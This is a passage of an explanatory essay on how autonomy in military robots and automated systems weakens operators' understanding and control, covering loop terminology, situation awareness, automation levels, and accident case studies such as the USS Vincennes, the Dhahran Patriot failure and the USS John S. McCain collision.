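# Military robots and their operators: how autonomy weakens human understanding and control

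## What does it mean for an operator to understand and control a robot?

Military robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them as programmed, usually with nobody aboard. They include tracked vehicles that soldiers send into buildings, drones, sentry guns and, on a broad definition, air-defence systems whose computers can identify an incoming missile and fire at it. Armed forces have had some of these for decades. *Hands on the Trigger* (ARI, 2026) lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Aegis combat system, the US Army's Patriot missiles and the Harpy class of loitering munition (a drone that circles until it detects a target, then dives on it). Under set conditions, each of these can select and engage targets without a person firing each shot.

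Most military robots have an operator, a person who directs, supervises or stops the system while it is in use. If the robot goes wrong, the operator should notice and step in. Whether they can depends on what the screen shows, how well they can predict what the robot will do next, and how many seconds they have to act. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have been developing terms for these problems since the 1970s, many of them in aviation and undersea robotics.

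### From remote control to autonomy

A squad might send a small tracked robot through a building to look for people and explosives. In the simplest arrangement, called teleoperation or remote control, the operator drives the robot with a joystick while watching its camera feed. The robots that searched the rubble of the World Trade Center in September 2001 all worked this way, according to Robin Murphy, who led a team there and whose account appears in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005). The rubble was too complicated, and the sensors too limited, for the robots to find their own way.

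Under supervisory control, the operator sets goals for the robot, monitors its progress and occasionally takes over. For example, the operator might mark a room on a map and leave the robot to work out how to get there. The idea owes much to the engineer Thomas Sheridan. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examined it for underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Taking over was awkward even then. One arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could unscrew a nut by following a stored program, and the operator could interrupt it by pulling on the control stick. But by then the stick and the arm were in different positions, so the software needed a separate "takeover" state to reconcile them before the operator could continue.

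With more autonomy, the robot can search the building and come back on a single order from the squad, without further instruction. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) define autonomy as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input once someone has activated it. This doesn't require intelligence, since a landmine and a toaster both run without human input after activation, using very simple switches. Because their tasks differ, Scharre and Horowitz think it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. The robot in the building, for example, may steer itself but rely entirely on its operator to open doors.

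### In, on and out of the loop

Suppose the robot also carries a small explosive charge for breaching locked doors. If it stops at each door and waits for a command, the operator is in the loop. If it blows the door open unless the operator overrides it, the operator is on the loop. If nobody can intervene once it has entered the building, the operator is out of the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorts robotic weapons the same way, by whether they select targets and deliver force only on a human command, subject to a human override, or without any human input.

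The boundaries between the three labels are not firm. Human Rights Watch counts some on-the-loop weapons as "fully autonomous" because supervision can be so thin that the person is effectively out of the loop. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), notes that the US Defense Department's directive uses "autonomous weapon system" for weapons both with and without a human supervisor. The directive does not require a human in the loop, though Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, found that Pentagon officials and world leaders often cite such a requirement.

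Being in the loop may also give an operator very little control. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on these weapons, which observed that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the machine's recommendations exercises little or no judgment. Being on the loop may mean stepping in late. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that people in that position are not expected to catch an error before it happens, though they may be able to switch the automation off afterwards or change how it behaves next time. That is tolerable for a robot that maps rooms, but it is a weak safeguard for one that blows doors open.

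*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that the "loop" metaphor conflates two different things. In a control loop, information flows from the sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the motors. A person in that loop can change what happens. In an information loop, as when people ask a colleague to keep them in the loop, a person is kept informed but is normally expected to do nothing. An operator whose screen reports that the robot has just breached a door is in the information loop but not the control loop. The paper uses "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to describe using the phrase "in the loop" to make a system sound safe without showing what the human changes.

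Wilson and colleagues mainly criticize loop language when it is applied to software that sorts people or cases, where they think no true control loop exists. The metaphor came from robots, and for them it can be literally accurate. The critique therefore doesn't rule out loop language for military robots, but it does raise the question of whether a given robot and its operator form a true control loop. Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of over a hundred studies in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, with the losses occurring in decision tasks. That is a demanding comparison, since a pair can do worse than its stronger member and still beat the weaker one. Even so, the finding counts against the assumption that adding a person improves any system.

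### Situation awareness

To use either loop, the operator has to know what is going on. This is usually called situation awareness, and the engineer Mica Endsley gave the usual definition in 1988. It has three levels: perceiving the relevant things in one's surroundings, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they will do in the near future.

In the building, perception means noticing that the robot has stopped halfway down a corridor. Comprehension means knowing that it stopped because its laser scanner registered a hanging plastic sheet as a wall. Projection means realising that the robot will now look for another route, and that the only one runs through a room where two members of the squad are standing. An operator can have the first level without the others, with every reading on the screen correct and up to date but no idea why the robot stopped.

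The National Academies cite a review by Endsley that found 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. Critics have replied that the review included only positive and statistically significant correlations, which partly guarantees that result. An older criticism is that investigators infer lost awareness from a bad outcome and then use it to explain that outcome. Murphy's work on search teams illustrates the risk of such circular reasoning. The National Research Council summary reports that operators with high awareness were nine times more likely to find a victim. But expert observers rated the operators' awareness while watching them do the task, so the ratings may partly reflect the success they seemed to predict. Studies that measure awareness separately from performance, for instance by pausing a simulation and questioning the operator, deserve more weight.

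### Levels and stages of automation

An operator and a robot can divide the work in many ways between joystick control and full autonomy. Sheridan and Verplank arranged these on a scale of ten levels. The table paraphrases the simplified wording that later researchers adopted and applies it to one task, choosing a route through the building.

| Level | What the computer does | The robot in the building |
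|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator picks the route and steers |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | The screen shows every passable route |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | The screen shows the best three |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen highlights one route |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The robot waits for the operator to press "go" |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it in a set time | The robot leaves after ten seconds unless the operator cancels |
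| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The robot drives off and reports its route |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The operator must open a menu to find the route |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program selects the event for reporting | The operator hears of some detours and not of others |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the person | The robot accepts no input and need not report |

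Level 5 corresponds to being in the loop, and level 6 to being on it. From level 7 to level 9, the person has no power over the action, and only the reporting gets worse. The ladder therefore measures control at its lower levels and information at most of its upper ones, two things that the word "loop" does not distinguish.

A single number also cannot describe a machine that does several jobs, so in 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided any task into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and allowed each stage its own level. The robot's scanner may gather data without human help, and its software may label a shape as a person, but its choice of route may need approval and its breaching charge may fire only on command. A similar division applies to weapons. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a Samsung sentry gun that finds its targets automatically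 through motion detectors, but whose trigger is not autonomous. Precision-guided munitions are nearly the reverse, because a person picks the target and the munition then moves and detonates autonomously.

In a 2012 study, the US Defense Science Board abandoned levels of autonomy, and other critics object that such scales treat people and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders, including Endsley, answer that the scales give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and let experimenters vary one thing at a time. The National Academies committee interprets the experiments as showing that automation reduces people's awareness least when it helps them take in a situation, and most when it runs a whole function from data to action. Automating a whole function can lead to the out-of-the-loop performance problem, in which a person who has only been monitoring cannot take over well when the automation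 fails.

### Seeing, predicting and changing in time

These distinctions reduce to three tests for any robot: whether its operator can see what it is doing, predict what it will do, and change its behavior in time. Seeing includes understanding, so an operator who watches a dot move across a map but cannot tell the purpose of the robot's movement fails the first test.

A system can pass the test of control and fail the test of understanding, or the reverse. If the video freezes, an operator with a stop button can still stop the robot but has no basis for deciding whether to. An operator who knows the robot's route by heart can predict where it will go even after the radio link fails, but can no longer change what it does.

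An operator can intervene in time only if the delay in the picture, the time the operator takes to recognise the problem and react, and the delay before the command takes effect add up to less than the time left before the harm. Suppose the robot is rolling at one metre per second towards an open stairwell four metres away. The video arrives half a second late. The operator needs two seconds to make out the gap and one to hit the button, and the robot needs half a second to receive the command and brake. These delays total four seconds, by which time the robot has reached the edge.

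All three tests concern the operator during use, which some governments would say is too narrow. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override, from indirect control, which comes from designing and testing a machine until people have grounds to trust it. The US directive relies heavily on indirect control. Good testing helps an operator predict a machine that behaves as it did in trials, but it helps little when the machine meets something the trials left out. For that reason, advocates of "meaningful human control" want more than a good test record. Their proposed standard would require people to have enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to answer for its effects.

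### Why armed forces want autonomy

The most obvious reason to give military robots autonomy is speed. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that have a human-supervised autonomous mode, meant for when attacks on bases and vehicles come too fast for a person to respond. If someone had to approve each shot, some incoming missiles would get through. Automation can also protect the operator. The US Air Force has fitted fighter aircraft with a system that takes the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but add that it may make pilots complacent.

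Radio links are another reason to make robots autonomous. An enemy can jam them, and a teleoperated robot that loses its link is useless until the link returns. Even a working link has limited capacity, which is a particular problem for ground robots because they need more detailed imagery than aircraft do. A robot that steers itself can send back less data. At the workshop that the National Research Council summarised, Charles Shoemaker of the Army Research Laboratory named lower data rates among the Army's motives for autonomy, along with better survivability and less work for supervisors.

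He also named span of control, meaning one operator for many machines. The Army was far from this at the time. In field trials in Afghanistan, each robot needed at least two soldiers, one to control it and one to watch their surroundings, and a project that sent robots into abandoned mines used nine people for one robot. Experimental vehicles looked more promising. Over 600 kilometres of runs, they covered 93 percent of the distance autonomously at one site and 96 percent at another, urban site, with human interventions lasting one to three minutes.

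Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University offered a way to calculate how many robots one person can operate. Neglect time is how long an operator can turn away from a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring its performance back up. If a robot tolerates six minutes of neglect and then needs two minutes of attention, one person can in principle run four of them in rotation. In every eight minutes, each robot gets two minutes of attention and goes unwatched for the other six.

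## How do design and programming decisions push the operator out of the loop?

In this calculation, Goodrich assumes that an operator who returns to a neglected robot can work out what it is doing and correct it. The operator's ability to do this depends on what officials wrote into the software requirements and what engineers chose to show on the screen. Some of these choices may be decades old by the time a crew has to rely on them.

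In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces several military accidents to design and programming decisions. His software development lifecycle theory holds that accidents become more likely when developers hear from operators only at the end of a project. He supports it mainly with four American cases, three accidents and one success, and more briefly with a missile-defence failure in 1991.

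Not all of these systems are robots, since one steered a crewed destroyer and another scheduled flights. But the people using them, like a robot's operator, could see and act only through software. Mulgaonkar, Dobbs and colleagues (2002), writing for a US Army advisory panel in *Ad Hoc Study on Human Robot Interface Issues*, found a disconnect between the soldiers who would use robots and the process that developed them. They cited the USS Vincennes, a warship that shot down an airliner, as an example of what careless interface design can lead to, and feared similar disasters with robots.

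### Waterfall development

Waterfall development builds software in a fixed sequence. Officials write the requirements, designers work out the system's structure, programmers write the code, testers check it against the requirements, and operators receive it only at the end. If the requirements for the robot that searches buildings call for it to report its position every second, the contractor will deliver that and pass the test. Years later, a soldier trying it out may point out that she needs to know why it has stopped. If the route-planning code doesn't record the reason, no change to the screen can show it to her. The contractor would have to rewrite the planner, repeat the tests and perhaps renegotiate the contract, so the army will be tempted to field the robot as it is and add a warning to the manual.

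Under iterative development, often called "agile", the team would have given soldiers a crude version early, watched them use it, revised it, and repeated the cycle many times. The soldiers would have made the same complaint while the planner was still small and easy to change.

Ding describes three ways in which late feedback leads to accidents. Developers produce confusing controls and displays because nobody who will use them under stress has tried them. They miss hazards that would be obvious to someone who knew how crews run the equipment. And when operators discover a hazard in final tests or in service, the design is by then too expensive to change. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, told Ding that one early interface for the Patriot air-defence system was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded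 the interface because it had already paid for it.

Ding cites an estimate that the concept stage accounts for 70 to 90 percent of the decisions that affect safety. The estimate comes from 1984 work on military aircraft, so the exact range is not reliable, but it suggests why testing at the end can do so little to repair early mistakes.

The theory also needs a broad definition of failure. Engineers usually say software has failed when it does not meet its specification. By that standard, investigators could find that the software worked on the McCain, the destroyer in one of Ding's cases. Ding counts a system as a failure if it meets every written requirement but not its users' needs.

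The Defense Department has long known about the problem. In 2010 a National Research Council report described user involvement in the department's software projects as often "too little and too late". Ding attributes the lack of change partly to politics. The large contractors know how to win and run waterfall contracts, and could lose business to newer firms if the rules changed. Many senior procurement officials also learned their trade under the waterfall method.

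### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, while the ship was also pursuing Iranian gunboats.

The ship's Aegis system classified targets and paired them with weapons automatically. The official investigation found that the system had supplied accurate data. The aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would, but crew members reported that it was descending as it approached.

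One reason may be that the display gave an aircraft's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find that out, operators had to read the number, remember it or write it down, read it again later and subtract. If the first reading is 9,000 feet and the second, five seconds later, is 9,200, the aircraft is climbing at 40 feet per second. This is easy to work out in a quiet room, but an operator in combat who misremembers the first number as 9,400 will conclude that the aircraft is diving at the same speed. In terms of situation awareness, Aegis helped the crew perceive the aircraft's altitude, but they had to do mental arithmetic to comprehend how it was changing and project where the aircraft was going.

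Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s at RCA, the prime contractor, had foreseen this problem. He had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. Few others on the software project had such experience. Jaffe wanted the display to include a rate-of-change indicator for altitude, and told Ding that the dispute over it ended with him "literally screaming at my boss".

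Jaffe acknowledged that RCA's managers had some good arguments against the indicator. The display had little room, and more symbols might overload the operator. The radar beam was also wide enough vertically to make the calculation less reliable, and an indicator that flickered between "climbing" and "descending" might have been worse than none. Jaffe's supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for the indicator. Testing both displays with experienced crews would have shown which they misread, but RCA was working under a Defense Department software standard that relied on the waterfall model and restricted joint revision of the specifications. By Jaffe's account, the company sent the Navy a requirements document, and the Navy responded with a single meeting of a few hours. The officers who advised RCA were senior project managers who had not operated these systems.

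Later testing did not make up for this. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, published a review of Aegis tests three weeks after the shootdown. RCA's test site in New Jersey was on land and could not fire live missiles. In the sea trials, threats came only from a predictable area, and crews could tell an attack was about to start when other aircraft left the range. The GAO had finished its interviews in March 1988, before the shootdown, so hindsight cannot have shaped the answers.

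The false reports of a descent may also have come from a reassigned track number. Radar systems give each aircraft a track number, and the Vincennes had labelled Flight 655 as 4474 while another American ship, the USS Sides, had labelled it 4131. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Ann Dotterway reconstructed what may have happened next. Aegis put the airliner under 4131 and, without alerting the crew, reassigned 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. When somebody on the Vincennes then asked about 4474, the system returned accurate data for the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

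The evidence does not establish which of these happened, or whether both did. Dotterway also considered a simpler possibility, that someone mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for its altitude. Jaffe's indicator would probably have exposed that mistake. It would not have revealed a reassigned track number, and might have made the confusion worse by showing a clear "descending" beside 4474. In each explanation, the crew needed information that Aegis could have displayed but did not.

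Early investigators favored a psychological explanation called scenario fulfilment, in which people who expect an attack disregard evidence that does not fit. Ding sides with later researchers, who put more weight on overload and awkward displays. The two explanations are compatible, because an ambiguous display makes it easier for people to see what they expect.

### The Patriot at Dhahran, 1991

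On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

When a Patriot battery's radar detects an object that looks like a Scud, the computer calculates a small region, called the range gate, where the object should be when the radar next scans. If the object appears there, the system confirms it as a Scud and tracks it. The computer filters out anything outside the gate, so if the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile.

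To position the gate, the computer needed the missile's velocity and the time since the last detection. Its clock counted time in whole tenths of a second, so one hour was 36,000. The software multiplied this count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction (0.000110011...), as one third is in decimal, and the computer could store only 24 bits of it. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), calculated that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

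That is a tiny error, but it grows with the time on the clock. After one hour, or 3,600 seconds, it comes to 3,600 ÷ 1,048,576, or 0.0034 seconds. After 100 hours it is 360,000 ÷ 1,048,576, or 0.3433 seconds. GAO gives these figures for its effect on the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
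| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances imply a missile moving at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At that speed, the final shift would be about 575 metres, which is still far too large.

The clock error alone should not have mattered. Skeel points out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so if both times are wrong by the same proportion, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. But programmers had added a more accurate time-conversion routine to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and they did not put it in all of the roughly half a dozen places where the program needed it. The computer therefore subtracted an inaccurate time from an accurate one, which left the full 0.3433-second error in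 the result.

The Army had designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place for days, and nobody had expected one to run for so long. Ding uses Dhahran to illustrate hazards that developers miss because they do not know how crews will use a system.

By the time of the attack, however, the Army knew about this problem. On 11 February, its Patriot Project Office in Alabama received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Project officials said that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. Since the shift is proportional to time, the system would reach that limit after 8 × 50 ÷ 20, or about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the shift would be 250 percent. GAO found that Army officials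 had not used the Israeli data to calculate this limit. They assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours or more at a time.

They wrote a correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, without defining "very long". The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. In the meantime, the crew could have reset the clock by restarting the computer, which took 60 to 90 seconds, but nobody had told them how often to do it.

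These details weaken Ding's claim that a better-run Army could not have prevented the failure. If a message on 21 February had ordered a restart every eight hours, it might well have prevented it, and sending clear messages is part of running an army. Skeel's account also complicates the case for changing software more often as a remedy for waterfall development. GAO counted six modifications to the Patriot's software during the conflict, and in Skeel's account an incomplete modification turned a harmless rounding error into a dangerous one. A better clock might not have saved the barracks anyway, because there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

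### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain misunderstood their own ship, rather than an aircraft as the Vincennes crew had. Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer turned across the path of the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The crew thought they had lost steering. The US National Transportation Safety Board called this a "perceived" loss in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, because the steering had not malfunctioned.

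The McCain had a new touch-screen system for steering, propulsion and navigation, made by Northrop Grumman. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who investigated the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, say that saving labour was one of its main attractions. A destroyer's bridge might hold a dozen people or more, and the new system would let as few as three stand watch there. Sailors could also steer from several stations. In the normal, computer-assisted mode, steering passed from one station to another only when sailors at both had pressed a button. In "backup manual" mode, sailors at one station could take the steering without the agreement of those at the other. The designers sensibly allowed this so that, if an attack destroyed the bridge, sailors elsewhere could take over without waiting for an answer.

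The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, had put the system into backup manual mode. The system had given repeated false alarms, and he and two other captains considered its automated functions too complex for crowded waters. At about 5.20 a.m. he saw that the helmsman was having trouble controlling both course and speed, and ordered a second sailor to take over speed control at the neighbouring station, the lee helm.

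Control of the steering also moved to the lee helm. The NTSB thought somebody there had probably taken it by mistake, but the sailors involved denied touching the steering controls. The helmsman then turned a wheel that no longer moved the rudders, and called out that he had lost steering. Both screens showed which station was in control, but in a small box of green text only slightly larger than ordinary print.

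The ship needed a little right rudder to hold its course, and since nobody was applying any, it began to turn left. The McCain had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle, and the software normally "ganged" the throttles so that changing one changed both. During the transfer they became separated. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed the left shaft without realising that the right one was still set to 20 knots, which made the turn worse. Sanchez recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders centred while the ship swung to the left.

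An emergency button should have cleared up the confusion by giving control to whichever station pressed it, but many of the crew believed that the button on the bridge sent control to the station at the stern. So when a sailor at the stern pressed the button there and took control of the steering, another pressed the one on the bridge and took it back. According to the U.S. Navy's *Comprehensive Review* (2017) of that year's accidents, steering moved between stations four times in the last two minutes. The ships collided three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

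Each sailor controlled only part of the ship, and none of them knew which part, although an observer on the bridge would have seen people at the controls and thought them in the loop. Physical throttles would have made one of the errors harder to miss, because a pair of levers in different positions shows at a glance, or by touch, that the shafts are running differently.

The system's problems also fit Ding's account of hazards that are discovered too late. According to Miller and colleagues, the Navy found in 2014 that one component malfunctioned when it was tracking more than 150 vessels, and had sailors delete some of them. Eight of the first twelve ships with an earlier version of the integrated bridge reported intermittently losing control of the throttles when changing speed quickly. The Navy took nine months to fix this across the fleet. Most of the operators its reviewers interviewed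 considered the touch-screen throttle unusable and controlled speed with a trackball and buttons instead.

The U.S. Navy reviewers found that designers tended to add automation for economic reasons, such as smaller crews, without considering the effect on operators trained on older equipment. The Navy had a centre of expertise in human factors at Dahlgren, Virginia, but the leading experts there had taken no part in specific reviews during the modernisation of the bridge. The reviewers compared this with Boeing, which kept conventional controls in the 777 when it introduced electronic flight controls and worked to make them feel the same to pilots.

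The NTSB found that the software's design had made the operators' errors more likely, but it identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the crew could have recovered the steering, and probably avoided the collision, by pressing the emergency button at the bridge console when the helmsman first called out. To do so, they would have needed to know what the button did, but the chief petty officer responsible for training them had received an hour's instruction or less, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control.

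### Kessel Run and the Kabul airlift, 2021

Ding examines the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 to see whether a different way of building software produces better results. The United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people, and the US Air Force planned the arrivals and departures with a tool from Kessel Run, its own software organisation. Kessel Run develops software in short cycles, with frequent testing and user feedback. It had taken over from a project awarded to Lockheed Martin in 2006, which had still involved users very little ten years after officials set its requirements.

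Kessel Run's tool was not ready for Kabul either. The airlift grew to 2,627 flights, more than the software could comfortably handle, and it began to load poorly. Within 12 hours, engineers had added computing capacity and made the mission displays more compact. Liaison officers told them what the planners needed, and the engineers tested each change in a separate copy of the system before releasing it. Brian Beachkofski, who led Kessel Run at the time, told Ding that such repairs would have been impossible if users had first received the software in a single "big bang" release.

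In contrast, the Patriot correction reached the battery at Dhahran 15 days after the first Israeli data. Some of that time was unrelated to waterfall development. The Army finished the correction in five days and spent the other ten delivering it, a delay it blamed on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime.

Kabul is also an easier test than the accidents. If the planning tool had failed, an aircraft might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and landed somewhere that would not accept its passengers. That would have been serious, but planners would usually have had longer to notice a mistake than the four minutes available on the Vincennes. Ding acknowledges that the stakes differed and that one successful mission cannot show how safe the method is over years. The case shows that close contact with users can speed up a repair, but it is weaker evidence about whether such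 contact prevents errors that kill people before anyone can fix them.

### Normal accidents and high reliability organisations

Two older theories explain military accidents but largely leave out how the software was developed. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accidents theory, arguing that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Tightly coupled systems need firm central control, while complex ones need people on the spot to use their judgment, and no organisation can fully provide both. A standard example is the false alarm of 1979, when American missile-warning computers reported a major Soviet attack after training data entered the system at the same moment as a brief circuit failure at a ground station.

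If the track number really was reassigned on the Vincennes, the shootdown looks like an accident of this kind. Two ships labelled the same aircraft, a computer reconciled the labels, and the old number went to another aircraft that happened to be descending. Ding replies that the developers should have anticipated the general problem, even if nobody could have predicted the coincidence. Operators will keep using a number they already know, so the system should alert them when it changes. The problem with the McCain's touch screens was also foreseeable, since they conflicted with the Navy's own design principles.

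Accidents are easy to call predictable in hindsight, so Ding's case is most convincing where someone warned beforehand, as Jaffe did in the 1970s and the Israelis did in February 1991. It is weaker on the track numbers, where the main evidence that people already knew of the risk is an interview from 2023.

High reliability theory is more hopeful. Its proponents studied organisations with excellent safety records, including the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, and concluded that good practice can keep dangerous technology safe. These organisations learn from small failures, defer to experienced people and let them depart from procedure when necessary. On this view, the McCain collided because its crew lacked training and rest. The NTSB found that the sailors on the bridge were acutely fatigued. On the Vincennes, few operators had managed Aegis under stress, and one officer reportedly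 used his screen to stick notes on.

Ding has a good answer in the case of Sanchez, a captain with 19 years in the Navy who distrusted the automation and bypassed it, much as the theory would recommend. In doing so, he removed the safeguard that required two sailors to agree to a transfer, a danger the manuals did not make clear to him. A defender of the theory could respond that a captain acting on conversations with two colleagues is hardly an organisation learning from failure. A reliable navy would have collected those complaints, found out what backup mode did and drilled its crews in it.

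Ding does not claim that the older theories are wrong, and the most persuasive version of the argument combines all three theories. Developers decide how complex and tightly coupled a system will be, and whether its crew gets the displays and documents needed to run it reliably. The Vincennes and McCain cases support this claim, but they do not show that development matters more than training, which would have helped on the McCain even with the same software.

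### How far the evidence goes

The biggest gap in Ding's evidence is the lack of accident rates. Waterfall was the Defense Department's usual method, so investigators would find it behind most military software, safe or unsafe. The McCain's bridge system ran on other destroyers for years without a major accident. Showing that waterfall development raises the risk would require comparing accident rates across many systems built in different ways. Ding chose accidents that other scholars regarded as typical of the older theories, which makes the comparison between explanations fairer but cannot measure how much risk any of them accounts for.

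The theory combines two complaints, that developers work in a fixed order and that they don't listen to operators, but the second seems to matter more. Northrop Grumman kept improving the bridge system used on the McCain over the years, so the controls differed from ship to ship, and the wider modernisation of the fleet's bridges was piecemeal. The Patriot's software also changed repeatedly during the Gulf War. Despite these revisions, both systems suffered because the people making them did not know, or did not ask, what crews were doing. A contractor could adopt short development cycles and still involve operators no more than before.

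Some of the evidence relies on memory. Ding interviewed Jaffe in March 2023 about arguments Jaffe had lost nearly fifty years earlier. Beachkofski was describing the success of an organisation he had led. The interviews are useful because official inquiries into military accidents tend not to cover the design process, but documents from the time, such as the GAO's review of Aegis testing, are stronger evidence.

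All four cases are American, which Ding attributes to practical limits on access to archives and interviewees. The theory may well apply to other armed forces that buy software from contractors, but *Machine Failing* does not test it on them. Ding also does not recommend iterative development for everything. Operators, like developers, cannot foresee every use of a system, and for nuclear command and control it may be too dangerous to start without a full specification and correct mistakes later.

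## What happens to a person who watches automation instead of doing the task?

The crews in these accidents had confusing displays and controls, but an operator with a clear screen can also lose track of a robot, because watching a machine do a task is different work from doing it. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), gave the classic explanation, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Her central irony was that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on the person supervising it.

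### The tasks that designers leave to people

Designers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable. Bainbridge pointed out that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of problems once a system is running. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, so the operator may end up with an arbitrary collection of jobs and little help with any of them.

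Suppose a robot that searches buildings can steer and map on its own, but its operator must still free it when it gets stuck and judge whether a wire across a doorway is a trap. The operator may have nothing to do for forty minutes and then face both problems at once. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) warned US Army air-defence planners about such leftover jobs, in which the workload may be too heavy or too light, or the tasks may not fit together. The last problem is the easiest to overlook. Operators need a mental model of how their actions change what the machine does, and it is hard to form one from a few unconnected tasks.

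Monitoring is one of the tasks that automation leaves to people. Bainbridge thought it the strangest of them and called it "an impossible task". Engineers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then ask a person to check those decisions. The computer weighs more factors, and weighs them faster, so nobody can follow its reasoning in real time. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgment was too poor to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

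### Attention drifts

Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Some managers make operators write down readings at intervals to keep them alert, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

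Much of the lost attention goes to unrelated thoughts. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, reviewed studies in which people's minds wandered between 24 and 60 percent of the time. In one, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had pilots fly the approach to an airport in a simulator and interrupted them to ask what they were thinking about. The pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation, when they had no need to interact with the system. They tended to use the free time to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead, which automation is supposed to let them do.

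Gouraud and colleagues suggest that operators who trust a system stop giving it their full attention, which lets their minds wander. They accept that mind wandering could also make operators more willing to trust the system.

### Comprehension fades

An operator may watch the screen and still understand less of what it shows. In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. Participants worked under conditions ranging from fully manual to fully automated, then had to make the decisions themselves when the expert system failed.

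In Endsley and Kiris's study, people with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the automation failed. Automation had weakened people's comprehension of the situation but not their perception of it, and the loss was smaller when they kept more control over the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People who choose a route themselves have to compare the alternatives, and they remember why one was better. When a computer chooses, they can read the same information without making that comparison.

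Bainbridge had described something similar in control rooms. Experienced operators kept conclusions and predictions in their heads, such as which temperature would need attention next, rather than raw readings. These took time to build up, and operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer gets no such preparation and has to act on very little information.

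### Skill decays

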